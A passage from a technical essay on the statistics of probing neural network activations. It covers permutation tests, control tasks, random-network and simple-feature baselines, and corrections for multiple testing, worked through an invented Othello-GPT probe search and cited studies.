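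Measures of local similarity hardly changed. One of them is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. Its correlation with ability was 0.85 before calibration and 0.84 after. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which items' nearest neighbours become more similar across networks as the networks improve, but the distances between items do not.

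Every vision model was significantly similar to every language model at the 5% level (204 pairs), by both kinds of measure, including the measures that lost their trend. Most p-values were about 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles. Every pair can be significantly similar even if similarity does not increase from weaker models to stronger ones.

### The first layer with a signal

To find where in a network a variable first becomes decodable, researchers often compute a significance cutoff for each layer and report the start of the first run of, say, three consecutive layers whose probe results exceed their cutoffs. Requiring a run is meant to protect against single layers that pass by chance. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that it protects much less than one would expect, because neighbouring layers are correlated.

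Rahimimovassagh and colleagues first tested the rule on synthetic data imitating 200 proteins and a network with 65 stages, with a signal inserted from stage 20 onwards. With a weak signal and independent noise at each stage, the three-stage rule reported stage 22. With a correlation of 0.9 between the noise at neighbouring stages, it reported stage 1. The weak signal kept the scores close to the cutoff, so correlated noise could easily lift three neighbouring stages above it. A five-stage rule reported stage 20, but its uncertainty interval still ran from stage 0 to stage 22 and the researchers give only one result for each scenario, so the correct answer may have been partly luck. With strong signals, both rules gave the right answer.

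They then turned to Boltz-1, a network that predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. At each of its 48 blocks, they trained a linear probe to predict which residues (the building blocks of a protein) belong to a binding pocket. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which the chance level equals the share of positive examples, here about one residue in 15. They used 1,820 proteins, 534 of them for testing.

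To get a null distribution, the researchers shuffled the pocket labels within each protein 100 times and retrained the probes at all 48 layers. They used the same shuffle at every layer, so each one produced a curve of scores with realistic correlations between layers. They set each layer's cutoff at the fifth highest of its 100 shuffled scores. They then estimated each rule's false positive rate by testing each shuffled curve against cutoffs computed from the other 99. The table shows the range of these rates across four groups of proteins, and its last column gives the rate calculated for 48 independent layers.

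| Layers in a row above the cutoff | Shuffled curves with a false positive | If layers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% | 91% |
| 2 | 22–32% | 11% |
| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5–9% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 4–7% | 0.001% |

Correlation between layers makes it less likely that any layer exceeds its cutoff but much more likely that several in a row do. A researcher who drew a new shuffle for each layer would get numbers close to the last column and wrongly conclude that the three-layer rule almost never gives false positives. Separate shuffles make a test based on the maximum too strict and a test based on a run of layers far too lenient.

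With 100 curves per group, the rates for the five-layer rule are compatible with 5%. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues chose five layers using the synthetic data, before they looked at Boltz-1. Networks with more layers or stronger correlation will need a different number. One could also use the shuffles to set the threshold, by recording the longest run in each shuffled curve and comparing the longest real run with those.

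The choice of rule did not change the main result. All 48 layers were above the cutoff in all four groups, so the signal starts at the first block. The researchers had planned to compare the groups' starting layers, but they report that this comparison was uninformative. Their planned fallback was the layer at which a curve reaches 90% of its total gain over the first layer. For probes on single-residue activations, this was layer 14 to 22, and it was latest for proteins from a familiar family with an unfamiliar pocket.

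Shuffling within proteins preserves the number of pocket residues in each protein. It also scatters labels that may be clustered along the chain, so the shuffled scores probably vary somewhat less than they should, and the cutoffs may be slightly low. A small error in the cutoffs would not matter, because they were only about 0.016 above the chance level, while the lowest of the four groups peaked at more than three times chance.

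### Computing time

A whole-search test on the invented example takes *B* × 480 additional fits, or 480,000 for 1,000 shuffles. At one second per fit, that is about five and a half days on one processor. The shuffled searches are independent, so they can run in parallel. The network doesn't have to run again because the activations stay the same.

Ridge regression makes the test much cheaper. Let *X* be the matrix of training activations, *y* the training labels coded as +1 and −1, *X*<sub>test</sub> the test activations and λ the regularisation strength. The predictions on the test set are

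*X*<sub>test</sub>(*X*<sup>T</sup>*X* + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>*X*<sup>T</sup>*y* = *Hy*.

The matrix *H* depends on the activations and λ, but not on the labels, so the researcher computes it only once for each of the 40 combinations of layer and regularisation strength. Each new set of labels then requires one matrix-vector multiplication per combination. With 10,000 training positions and 200 test positions, the 12 targets and 1,000 shuffles need about 10<sup>12</sup> multiplications, which takes an ordinary computer seconds or minutes. A target with more than two classes needs one column of labels for each class.

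*Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model has seen a benchmark during training, relies on this shortcut. It estimates about 10<sup>11</sup> operations for 24 layers, 1,000 examples per set, five-fold cross-validation and 1,000 shuffles. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, because its predictions are not a linear function of the labels, so the permutation test becomes the part of the analysis that takes the most compute. A researcher can use ridge regression for both the real and the shuffled searches, then fit a logistic probe for the selected target. The p-value then applies to the ridge search, and *Excess Separability* lists as an open question whether the two kinds of probe rank layers the same way.

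Brain-imaging studies can involve up to several million voxels and often use tens of thousands of shuffles. *Speeding up Permutation Testing in Neuroimaging* (Hinrichs, Ithapu and colleagues, 2015) reduces the computation by arranging the results in a table with one row per voxel and one column per shuffle. Because voxels are correlated, many rows are similar, and a small part of the table is enough to predict the rest. The method computes 100 shuffles completely and then about 0.5% of the entries for each further shuffle. It was roughly 50 times faster than the full test and gave nearly the same distribution of maxima. It could also work for slow probes, though 480 probes have less redundancy to exploit than a million voxels.

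A simpler way to save time is to stop early when the result is clearly not significant. If 30 of the first 100 null maxima match or beat the real best score, another 900 shuffles won't bring *p* near 0.05.

### The winner and the runner-up

Suppose a search over the same 480 probes gives a best score of 70% for one target and 69.5% for another, and none of 999 shuffled searches gets above 65%. The whole-search *p* and the second target's adjusted p-value are both 0.001. This is strong evidence that the activations carry information about the board, and that both targets are decodable to some degree.

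There is hardly any evidence that the winner better describes what the network represents. The two scores differ by one position out of 200, and another 200 games could easily reverse the order. More shuffles wouldn't help, because each one removes the signal for both targets, and comparing them requires data with both signals present. The p-value also doesn't give the winner's true accuracy, which is probably below 70%.

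## What shuffled labels do not test

In the search with a best score of 70%, the shuffled searches gave strong evidence against the null hypothesis that the activations and the boards are unrelated, but hardly anyone would have believed that hypothesis. Othello-GPT receives the list of moves, which determines the board. Any network that carries part of its input forward will have activations related to the board, so a target that the move list predicts in a simple way, such as "a corner is occupied", will pass the test.

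The probes in *To See or To Please* (2026) detect whether a model that takes images and text has received the full image or is answering "blind", with a balanced accuracy of at least 99%. The paper considers the objection that any two kinds of input might be easy to separate in the activations. To answer it, the researchers trained probes on random labels for 1,000 examples that all included the full image. These probes stayed at chance, with no layer above 53% in any of three models. But the random labels split one kind of input into two arbitrary halves, so the control doesn't test whether any two different kinds are easy to separate. It shows only that the probes don't find differences where there are none.

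The weaker claim is enough for some questions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained probes to recover the positions and velocities of simulated objects from the activations of networks that learn to predict them. They report the probes' error as a percentage of the error with shuffled targets, which was 0% to 7% for positions in most conditions and 3% to 22% for velocities. They asked how much of the physical state survives in the activations, so it doesn't matter that the input already determines that state, though the same objection does matter for the claim that Othello-GPT computes the board.

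Three other comparisons test more specific null hypotheses:

| Comparison | Null hypothesis | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the target are unrelated | The activations carry some information about the target, possibly copied from the input |
| Control task | The probe does no better on the real labels than on arbitrary labels attached to the same items | Memorising a label for each item does not explain the score |
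| Randomly initialised networks | The target is no more decodable in the trained network than in untrained ones | Training made the target easier to decode |
| Simple input features | The activations predict the target no better than a stated set of features of the input | The activations make something available that a probe cannot get from those features |

### Control tasks

Suppose the target is a word's part of speech. "Walk" is often a verb, so a probe that recognises the word in the activations can learn to output "verb" whenever it occurs, even if the network has not worked out its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measures how much a probe can achieve by this kind of memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the recipe in two steps:

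1. Draw a random label for each distinct word in the vocabulary.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, in the training data and the test data.

A control task assigns each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears, so "walk" might be labelled an adjective everywhere. Unlike shuffled labels, these labels are consistent, so a probe can learn them if it recognises the words and has enough capacity to store a label for each. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels. If a probe gets 95% on the real task and 93% on the control task, its selectivity is two percentage points, and it could have reached 95% mostly by memorising a label for each word.

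Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones on part-of-speech labels, at similar accuracy. One reason is probably that a linear probe on *D* activations can fit arbitrary labels on at most *D* + 1 points, and a vocabulary usually has many more words than that.

This also limits where control tasks are useful. In Othello, the nearest equivalent of a word is the latest move, which has 60 possible values, far fewer than the 512 activations in a layer. If the latest move is easy to read from the activations, a linear probe can learn any labels attached to it and score close to 100% on the control task. The real target would then have negative selectivity no matter how well the network represented it.

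Other researchers have criticised control tasks on more general grounds. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task. The best model for the control task therefore just memorises each word's label, and the task doesn't look much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. It also depends on how clearly the activations identify each word, which is a property of the network. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on control labels, 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, though the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum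 Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations. Memorised labels take more bits, and the measure needs less tuning of the probe than selectivity does.

The most convincing controls randomise only what the researcher wants to test. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to success. States from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the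 main analysis beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another. In Othello, a researcher could shuffle boards only among positions with the same latest move. The null hypothesis would then be that the activations contain no information about the target beyond what the latest move provides.

### Randomly initialised networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input. Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) found that the untrained layers of an image classifier made handwritten digits easier for probes to classify. If a probe does as well on a random network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence that the network learned the target during training.

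*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a hypothesis test:

1. Choose a statistic *T*, such as the test accuracy of a probe, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Draw *B* networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Apply the same method to each one and record its *T*.
4. Compute *p* with the formula for shuffled searches, counting the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one.

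The paper tests three kinds of published probing results, each with 100 random networks. For the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the language model BERT did far better than guessing, but the trained network was not distinguishable from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The researchers note that the other layers still contain this information. Much of it is already available in the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and it survives passing through random layers.

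For the third target, the coordinates of places given their names, the researchers randomised the layers of a small Pythia model but kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45, and the random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than the random ones.

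The p-value measures how unusual the trained network would be among random ones, so a small *p* requires more than one random network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in three language models and repeated the same search on randomly initialised copies. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the random ones 0.60 to 0.68. The gap is large, but with one random network per model, the formula can't give a *p* below 0.5.

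### Simple input features

A random network shows what an architecture makes available by accident. A researcher can also skip the network and ask how well a few simple features of the input predict the target. Garg calls the answer the floor. The ceiling is how well the full input could predict the target, and the headroom is the difference between the two. The normalised score is

*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

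with *R*² as the score for numerical targets and accuracy for classes. A value of 0 means that the probe does no better than the simple features, and 1 means that it recovers everything the input determines.

The ceiling is 1 in Othello, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg used features that record whether each square has been played, by which player and how long ago. This is the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, so the headroom is what a network gains by computing the flips. In this analysis every predictor is linear, including the floor:

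| | Black / white / empty | Mine / yours / empty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from disc placement | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| Probe on the activations | 74.5% | 98.6% |
| Share of the headroom recovered | −7% | 93% |
| Probe on placement, one per square | 76.8% | 80.8% |
| Probe on placement and activations together | 76.7% | 98.9% |

The black/white probe does slightly worse than a record of who played where. It would still pass a test with shuffled labels easily.

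The last two rows test whether the activations add information to the features, which the normalised score can miss. A network may discard part of the input while computing something new, so a probe on its activations could score below the floor even though they add information. Comparing a probe trained on the features with one trained on the features plus the activations avoids this problem. Adding the activations changes accuracy by −0.1 points for black/white/empty and by +18 points for mine/yours/empty. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) takes a related approach to language models. It predicts the activations from static word embeddings, which assign each word the same numbers in every context, and then probes only the part of the activations that the embeddings don't predict.

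Garg also re-examined results on language models, using counts of words or short letter sequences as the simple features. For world places, these spelling features alone reached an *R*² of 0.61, and published probes on two Llama-2 models closed 70% and 77% of the gap between that score and a perfect 1. For places in New York City, spelling reached 0.33 (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37), while the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36. The place names often contain boroughs or street numbers, so these probe scores are not evidence that the models contain a map of the city.

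The normalised score becomes unstable when the headroom is small. In a study of whether a chatbot's activations reveal its user's age, gender, education and social class, the floors based on the conversations' wording were 92% to 98%, and the main probes scored 94% to 98%. The normalised scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.27, although each probe was within two points of its floor. The floor also depends on the choice of features. A nonlinear probe for black/white/empty recovers 72% of the headroom if the features are only the move number and the square, but 45% if they include disc placement. Garg recommends choosing the features before looking at the probe scores and reporting results for several sets, each containing the previous one.

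### Giving every rival the same search

Comparing the best of 480 probes with the result of a single attempt is unfair, so the method in step 3 of the random-network test has to include the whole search.

Return to the search with a best score of 70%, and call the winning target A. The researcher draws 99 random networks and runs the same games through them. These invented results show how the conclusion depends on how many probes each random network gets:

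| Probes trained on each random network | Average best score | Networks scoring at least 70% | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winning probe | 62% | 0 of 99 | 0.01 |
| Target A, all 40 combinations of layer and regularisation strength | 65% | 4 of 99 | 0.05 |
| All 480 | 66.5% | 9 of 99 | 0.10 |

The first row compares a trained network, scored on the best of twelve target definitions, with a random network scored on only one. By this comparison the result is significant at the 1% level, but one random network in eleven can match it when also scored on the best of twelve.

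The last row is fair but has a weakness of its own. If the 12 targets included "more than 30 discs on the board", which almost any network reveals, the trained and the random networks might all score 95% on it. The highest score would then say nothing about the other 11 targets. It is better to compare the networks target by target and to search for the largest gain:

1. For each network and target, take the best score over the 40 combinations.
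2. Subtract the average of the other 99 networks' best scores on that target.
3. Record each network's largest gain over the 12 targets.
4. Compute *p* from the trained network's rank among all 100 largest gains.

Suppose the runner-up, target B, scored 69.5%:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, best of 40 | 70% | 69.5% |
| Random networks, average best of 40 | 65% | 57% |
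| Gain over random networks | 5 points | 12.5 points |
| Floor from disc placement | 68% | 59% |
| Gain over the floor | 2 points | 10.5 points |

Comparison with random networks separates targets A and B, which shuffled labels could not do. If the random networks' scores on each target have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the targets are independent, a random network's largest gain over 12 targets averages 1.63 × 3, or about 5 points. Target A's gain is therefore unremarkable, while target B's is more than four standard deviations above average and gives *p* = 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 networks.

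Matching the search with a control task means drawing 12 random labelings and training all 40 probes on each. The chain-of-thought paper instead reuses the penalty chosen for the real probe. This slightly lowers the control's chance of scoring well, but hardly enough to explain an AUROC gap of 0.26 or more.

A baseline built on simple features has no layers to choose from, so its search can't exactly match the probe's. The researcher can still try all five regularisation strengths and several types of predictor for it. Garg used the validation data to choose the type of predictor for both the baseline and the probe.

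*Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) gives an idea of how much the search can matter for random networks. Its sentiment probes on random features averaged 57.8% test accuracy and peaked at 76%. Comparing a trained network's best score with that average would favor the trained network by about 18 points.

Random networks take more computation than shuffled labels, because each network has its own activations. Someone using ridge regression has to run every network on the games and recompute the matrix that turns labels into predictions. With 10,000 training positions and 512 activations, recomputing the matrices for 99 networks and 8 layers takes about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> multiplications, not counting those needed to run the networks. This is only about twice as many as 1,000 shuffles take on the same data. But the number grows with the square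 of the number of activations, and large language models have thousands per layer.

### Are random networks too weak or too strong?

Some baselines are too easy to beat. *Probing with Noise* (2022) trains probes on random vectors, which carry no information about the input, so the probes can learn only how common each class is. Random networks are a stronger baseline, but they can also lose information that the input contains. Nanda and colleagues' probes on a random Othello network did worse than always answering "empty", so beating them proves very little.

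The geography result has a milder version of this problem. The random layers lowered *R*² from the embeddings' 0.45 to 0.38, so trained layers that only preserved the embeddings would beat them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the network learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain, but that conclusion requires comparing the trained layers with 0.45. Spelling alone reached 0.61 on the same collection of places, though with a different data split and a more flexible set of predictors.

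One reply is to use other null networks, and the paper suggests re-randomising single blocks, using partly trained networks, or rotating the activations at random. Random rotation is useful for testing claims about single neurons, but it doesn't help with the probes in the invented search. A probe with a ridge penalty gives exactly the same predictions after a rotation, because its weights can rotate too at no extra penalty. Another reply is to compute the simple-feature floor as well and require the probe to beat both.

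The opposite complaint is that random networks are too strong a baseline, because they pass on so much of the input that a network with a real representation can fail to beat them. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that builds molecules step by step and compared it with an untrained copy on 32,054 molecules. The untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one on every property, and for drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Yet only the trained network could generate good molecules that chemists could make, so training had clearly achieved something. The paper concludes that its probes are insensitive to what training accomplished and should not be used as evidence of learned chemistry. This seems right to me as a general reading of a failed comparison, since the network may well represent the property even though the probe score can't show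 it.

A researcher in that position can look for a target that is harder to get from the input. Othello has both easier and harder targets. Li and colleagues call the comparison between the random and the trained network the key one. The difference was small for linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty, but a nonlinear probe's error was 25.4% to 26.4% on the random network, against 1.7% at best on the trained one. The random network came close to the trained one only when the probe depended mostly on which squares were empty.

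## Controlling error rates across many targets and layers

A researcher who tests 12 targets at 8 layers gets 96 p-values, whether the comparison is with shuffled labels, random networks or simple input features. Some will be low by chance. How strict the cutoff should be depends on which mistakes the researcher most wants to avoid.

### Two error rates

A researcher can limit the family-wise error rate (the probability of any false positive in the family) or the false discovery rate. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that the researcher declares positive, which statisticians call discoveries:

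FDR = E[*V* / max(*R*, 1)].

Here *R* is the number of discoveries, *V* is the number of false ones, and E is the average over many repetitions of the study. The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when there are no discoveries.

"The network represents which player is ahead" is a single claim, and one false positive is enough to make it wrong, so the family-wise error rate suits it. A map that shows where in the network each of 12 variables can be decoded makes 96 claims. If the researcher marks 40 cells as decodable and two are wrong, the map is still useful, and a false discovery rate of 5% allows about that many errors. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes false discovery rate control as much less conservative and therefore common in exploratory work.

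The family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal if there is no signal anywhere. Every discovery is then false, so the share of false discoveries is 100% whenever there is a discovery, and its average is the probability of making at least one.

The false discovery rate is an average over studies, so controlling it doesn't limit the proportion of false discoveries in any one list. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether language models' preferences are consistent across series of related choices, states that if it declares *k* series coherent, control at 5% guarantees that no more than about 0.05 × *k* of them are expected to be false. But all the discoveries in a list of four could be false, and in a network without signal every discovery is false. The rate also doesn't apply to the most striking item on the list, so a claim based on one cell picked from a map and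 reported in the abstract needs family-wise control.

### Four procedures

Take *m* p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, and a target error rate α of 0.05.

Under the **Bonferroni correction**, a result is significant if its p-value is at most α/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. Each true null hypothesis has at most an α/*m* chance of producing a false positive, and there are at most *m* of them, so the chance of any false positive is at most *m* × α/*m* = α. This bound holds however the tests depend on each other.

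**Holm.**

1. Compare the smallest p-value with α/*m*.
2. If it passes, compare the next with α/(*m* − 1), then α/(*m* − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first failure. That p-value and all larger ones are not significant.

Suppose *m*<sub>0</sub> of the null hypotheses are true. Before its first false positive, Holm's procedure has rejected only false null hypotheses, so at least *m*<sub>0</sub> hypotheses remain and the cutoff is at most α/*m*<sub>0</sub>. The chance that any of the *m*<sub>0</sub> true nulls has a p-value at or below α/*m*<sub>0</sub> is at most α. Holm's procedure therefore controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests, and it rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects.

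**Benjamini–Hochberg.**

1. Compare the *i*th smallest p-value with *i*α/*m*, for every *i*.
2. Find the largest *i* that passes.
3. Declare that p-value and all smaller ones significant, including any that missed their own cutoffs.

This procedure controls the false discovery rate. If a researcher runs *m* tests and counts every p-value up to some cutoff *t* as a discovery, they should expect at most *mt* false positives. With *k* discoveries, the false share is therefore at most about *mt*/*k*, and the procedure picks the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below α. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for a kind of positive dependence, in which a low p-value for a true null makes low p-values elsewhere more likely. Probes at neighbouring layers or with similar regularisation strengths plausibly depend on each other in this way, but nobody can be sure that a whole search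 does.

The **Benjamini–Yekutieli** procedure follows the same steps but divides every cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. This sum is 2.93 for ten tests and 6.75 for 480. With these smaller cutoffs, the procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence among the tests.

Suppose a researcher probes ten variables, with the layer and regularisation strength fixed in advance. The table gives the p-values and their adjusted versions, and each adjusted value can be compared directly with 0.05. The Bonferroni value is *m* times the p-value. The Holm value is (*m* − *i* + 1) times the *i*th p-value, or the adjusted value in the row above if that is larger. The Benjamini–Hochberg value is the smallest *m* × *p*<sub>(*j*)</sub>/*j* in row *i* and the rows below it, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli value is 2.93 times that. Values above 1 are set to 1, and significant values are in bold.

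| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | **0.004** | **0.004** | **0.004** | **0.012** |
| 2 | 0.0036 | **0.036** | **0.032** | **0.018** | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.060 | **0.048** | **0.019** | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.0075 | 0.075 | 0.053 | **0.019** | 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.26 | 0.16 | **0.047** | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.28 | 0.16 | **0.047** | 0.14 |
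| 7 | 0.041 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.059 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1 |

Seven variables pass without correction, two with Bonferroni, three with Holm and six with Benjamini–Hochberg. The fifth-smallest p-value, 0.026, misses its Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff of 0.025, but it still passes because the sixth, 0.028, is below its cutoff of 0.030.

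Benjamini–Yekutieli finds only one variable, fewer than Bonferroni, although the false discovery rate is the more lenient standard. Holm also controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests, because if the chance of any false positive is at most 5%, the expected share of false positives among the findings is at most 5% too. Holm is the better choice for a short list with few strong signals. With 480 tests, Benjamini–Yekutieli's cutoffs exceed Bonferroni's from the seventh rank on, so it helps when there are many discoveries. The researcher has to choose the procedure before seeing the p-values, because picking the one that gives the best result is another search.

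### Correcting the 63% probe

The best of the 480 probes got 126 of 200 positions right. The exact probability that a guessing probe does at least this well is

*p* = Σ<sub>*k*=126</sub><sup>200</sup> C(200, *k*) / 2<sup>200</sup> = 0.0001446.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies this p-value by 480, giving 0.0694, which is not significant. One more correct answer would have made the result significant, since 127 correct answers give a p-value of 0.0000821 and an adjusted p-value of 0.039.

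The 0.0694 is also the number of probes expected to score at least 63% if all 480 were guessing. Correlation between the probes doesn't change this, because the expected number is the sum of each probe's chance of scoring that high. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) lists p-values for ten patient characteristics in a cancer trial and deliberately does not cap its Bonferroni values at 1. One characteristic has a p-value of 0.35 and a Bonferroni value of 3.5. This can't be a probability, but it is the average number of the ten characteristics that would have p-values of 0.35 or less if none differed between the groups.

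Holm's procedure also starts at α/480, so it gives the same adjusted p-value of 0.0694, and no probe passes. Benjamini–Yekutieli gives 0.47 if no other probe comes close. The Benjamini–Hochberg result depends on the next-best probes. If the second- and third-best probes each got 125 positions right (p = 0.00025), the adjusted p-value of all three would be 480 × 0.00025/3 = 0.040, and all three would pass.

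When one probe scores well by chance, neighbouring probes usually do too. If the five regularisation strengths always gave identical scores, the search would effectively contain 96 tests, and Benjamini–Hochberg would correct for about that many.

But counting each probe as a discovery can produce misleading claims about targets. Suppose one target is decodable with all 40 combinations of layer and regularisation strength. With these 40 true discoveries, a false discovery rate of 5% allows two false ones. If those belong to two other targets, the researcher will report three decodable targets, two of them wrongly. A claim about targets therefore needs one p-value per target. The researcher can compute each p-value with a whole-search permutation test restricted to that target's 40 combinations, then apply Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to the 12 p-values.

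### How many shuffles a correction needs

The lowest possible permutation p-value with *B* shuffles is 1/(*B* + 1). Bonferroni correction over 480 tests multiplies it by 480, so reaching 480/(*B* + 1) ≤ 0.05 takes at least 9,599 shuffles, compared with 19 for a single test. With 9,599 shuffles, a probe passes only if its real score is higher than every shuffled score.

| Correction over 480 probes | Lowest adjusted p-value with 999 shuffles | Shuffles needed for a single probe to reach 0.05 |
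|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Holm | 0.48 | 9,599 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.48 for one probe, 0.048 if ten probes share the minimum | 9,599 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 1 for one probe, 0.050 if 65 probes share the minimum | 64,819 |
| Maximum statistic | 0.001 | 19 |

The maximum-statistic test avoids this problem because it computes only one p-value for the whole search. Using 9,599 shuffles would require fitting 4.6 million probes, almost ten times as many as a whole-search test with 999 shuffles. The binomial calculation also avoids this problem, but it assumes independent test positions and a known chance level. The textbook page *Multiple testing* calls Bonferroni overly conservative and recommends resampling methods from the same family as the maximum-statistic test when tests are highly related.

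Published p-values are sometimes the smallest that the number of random directions allows. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deletes a probe's direction from a network's activations and compares the resulting loss in accuracy on the network's task with the loss from deleting random directions. There are eight main tests (two tasks, two networks and two kinds of random direction), and after Holm's correction all p-values are at most 0.02. With 500 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501. For random directions chosen to match the variance along the probe's direction, the paper describes 200 per test, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/201. If four tests are at each minimum, Holm's largest adjusted p-value is 4/201, or 0.0199. The reported 0.02 therefore probably means that no random direction reduced accuracy as much as the probe's direction in any of the eight tests.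 With 480 tests, the same 500 random directions could not have produced an adjusted p-value below about 0.96.

The correction could not fix a problem with the test itself: the deletion damaged the network without removing the variable. Jiang trained new probes after the deletion, and they were as accurate as before (0.988 compared with 0.987 in one case). A large loss, even with a tiny p-value, therefore would not show that the network depended on the variable, though people often take it as evidence of this.

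*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tests which of 32 layers in a language model carry demographic information that affects its output. It corrects for the choice of layer with a maximum-statistic test that flips the signs of the measured effects, using the same flips at every layer. The 240 test items form only 12 groups. If the researcher flips whole groups, there are 4,096 sign patterns, so a two-sided p-value can't be below about 0.0005, regardless of how much computation is used. A Bonferroni correction for 32 layers raises this minimum to 0.016, which is still below 0.05, but a correction for 480 probes raises it to 0.23.

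The same paper found three cases in which the layer with the largest effect failed the correction while another passed with a smaller but steadier effect, so choosing the layer with the highest raw value would have picked the wrong one. For the combination of race and religion, layers 7 and 10 failed with effects of 0.0030 and 0.0026, while layer 1 passed with 0.0010, though the paper adds a caveat about selection for this case.

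The resolution problem also affected early uses of the false discovery rate in interpretability. Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, borrowed the approach from genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes and expect almost none to matter. They proposed drawing random directions in a network's activation space and testing whether moving along each one affected the network's classifications. A direction's p-value was the share of other random directions that scored at least as high, and they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select discoveries.

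Each candidate needed its own set of random directions to keep the tests independent, which took a lot of computation. Some candidates also had p-values of exactly zero, because moving along them raised the probability of a class for every example in it, the highest score possible. Because of these problems, Janik and Sankaran switched to the local false discovery rate, which estimates the null distribution from the bulk of the scores and then how likely each candidate is to belong to it. They tried this on 500 directions in a small network that had learned to sort points in a square into three classes. For the two classes separated by a mostly horizontal boundary, the method picked mostly vertical directions, as expected. For the third class, a disc in the middle, the directions varied.

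Researchers can also pool coarse p-values before correcting them. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether groups of neurons found by a clustering algorithm were more important to a network than random groups. They compared each group with only 19 random ones, so no single group could have a p-value below 0.05. They used Fisher's method to combine the ranks of all the groups in a network into one p-value, then applied Benjamini–Hochberg across networks, clustering methods and measures. The combined p-value can be very small, but it doesn't support a claim about any particular group.

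### Drawing the family

All these procedures take *m* as given, and the researcher decides what counts toward it. For the 63% probe, Bonferroni gives the following results:

| Family | Tests | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The winning probe | 1 | 0.00014 |
| Its target and regularisation strength at all layers | 8 | 0.0012 |
| Its target with all layers and regularisation strengths | 40 | 0.0058 |
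| The three targets in the paper | 120 | 0.017 |
| The whole search | 480 | 0.069 |
| The whole search and an equally large one on a second network | 960 | 0.14 |

Four of these six families give a significant result, and a motivated researcher can find an argument for each of them. If the researcher chooses the family after seeing the scores, the correction no longer controls the error rate.

A family can also be too large. In *Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Shaffer says that social surveys with thousands of variables need some control, but that keeping the error rate low over all potential comparisons is clearly impractical. A sensible rule is to include every test that could have led to the same claim. If the researcher would have announced "the network represents who is ahead" after success with any of the 12 definitions, at any layer, all 480 probes belong in the family. A search on a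 second network also belongs if the claim is that *some* network represents who is ahead, but not if the paper makes a separate claim about each network.

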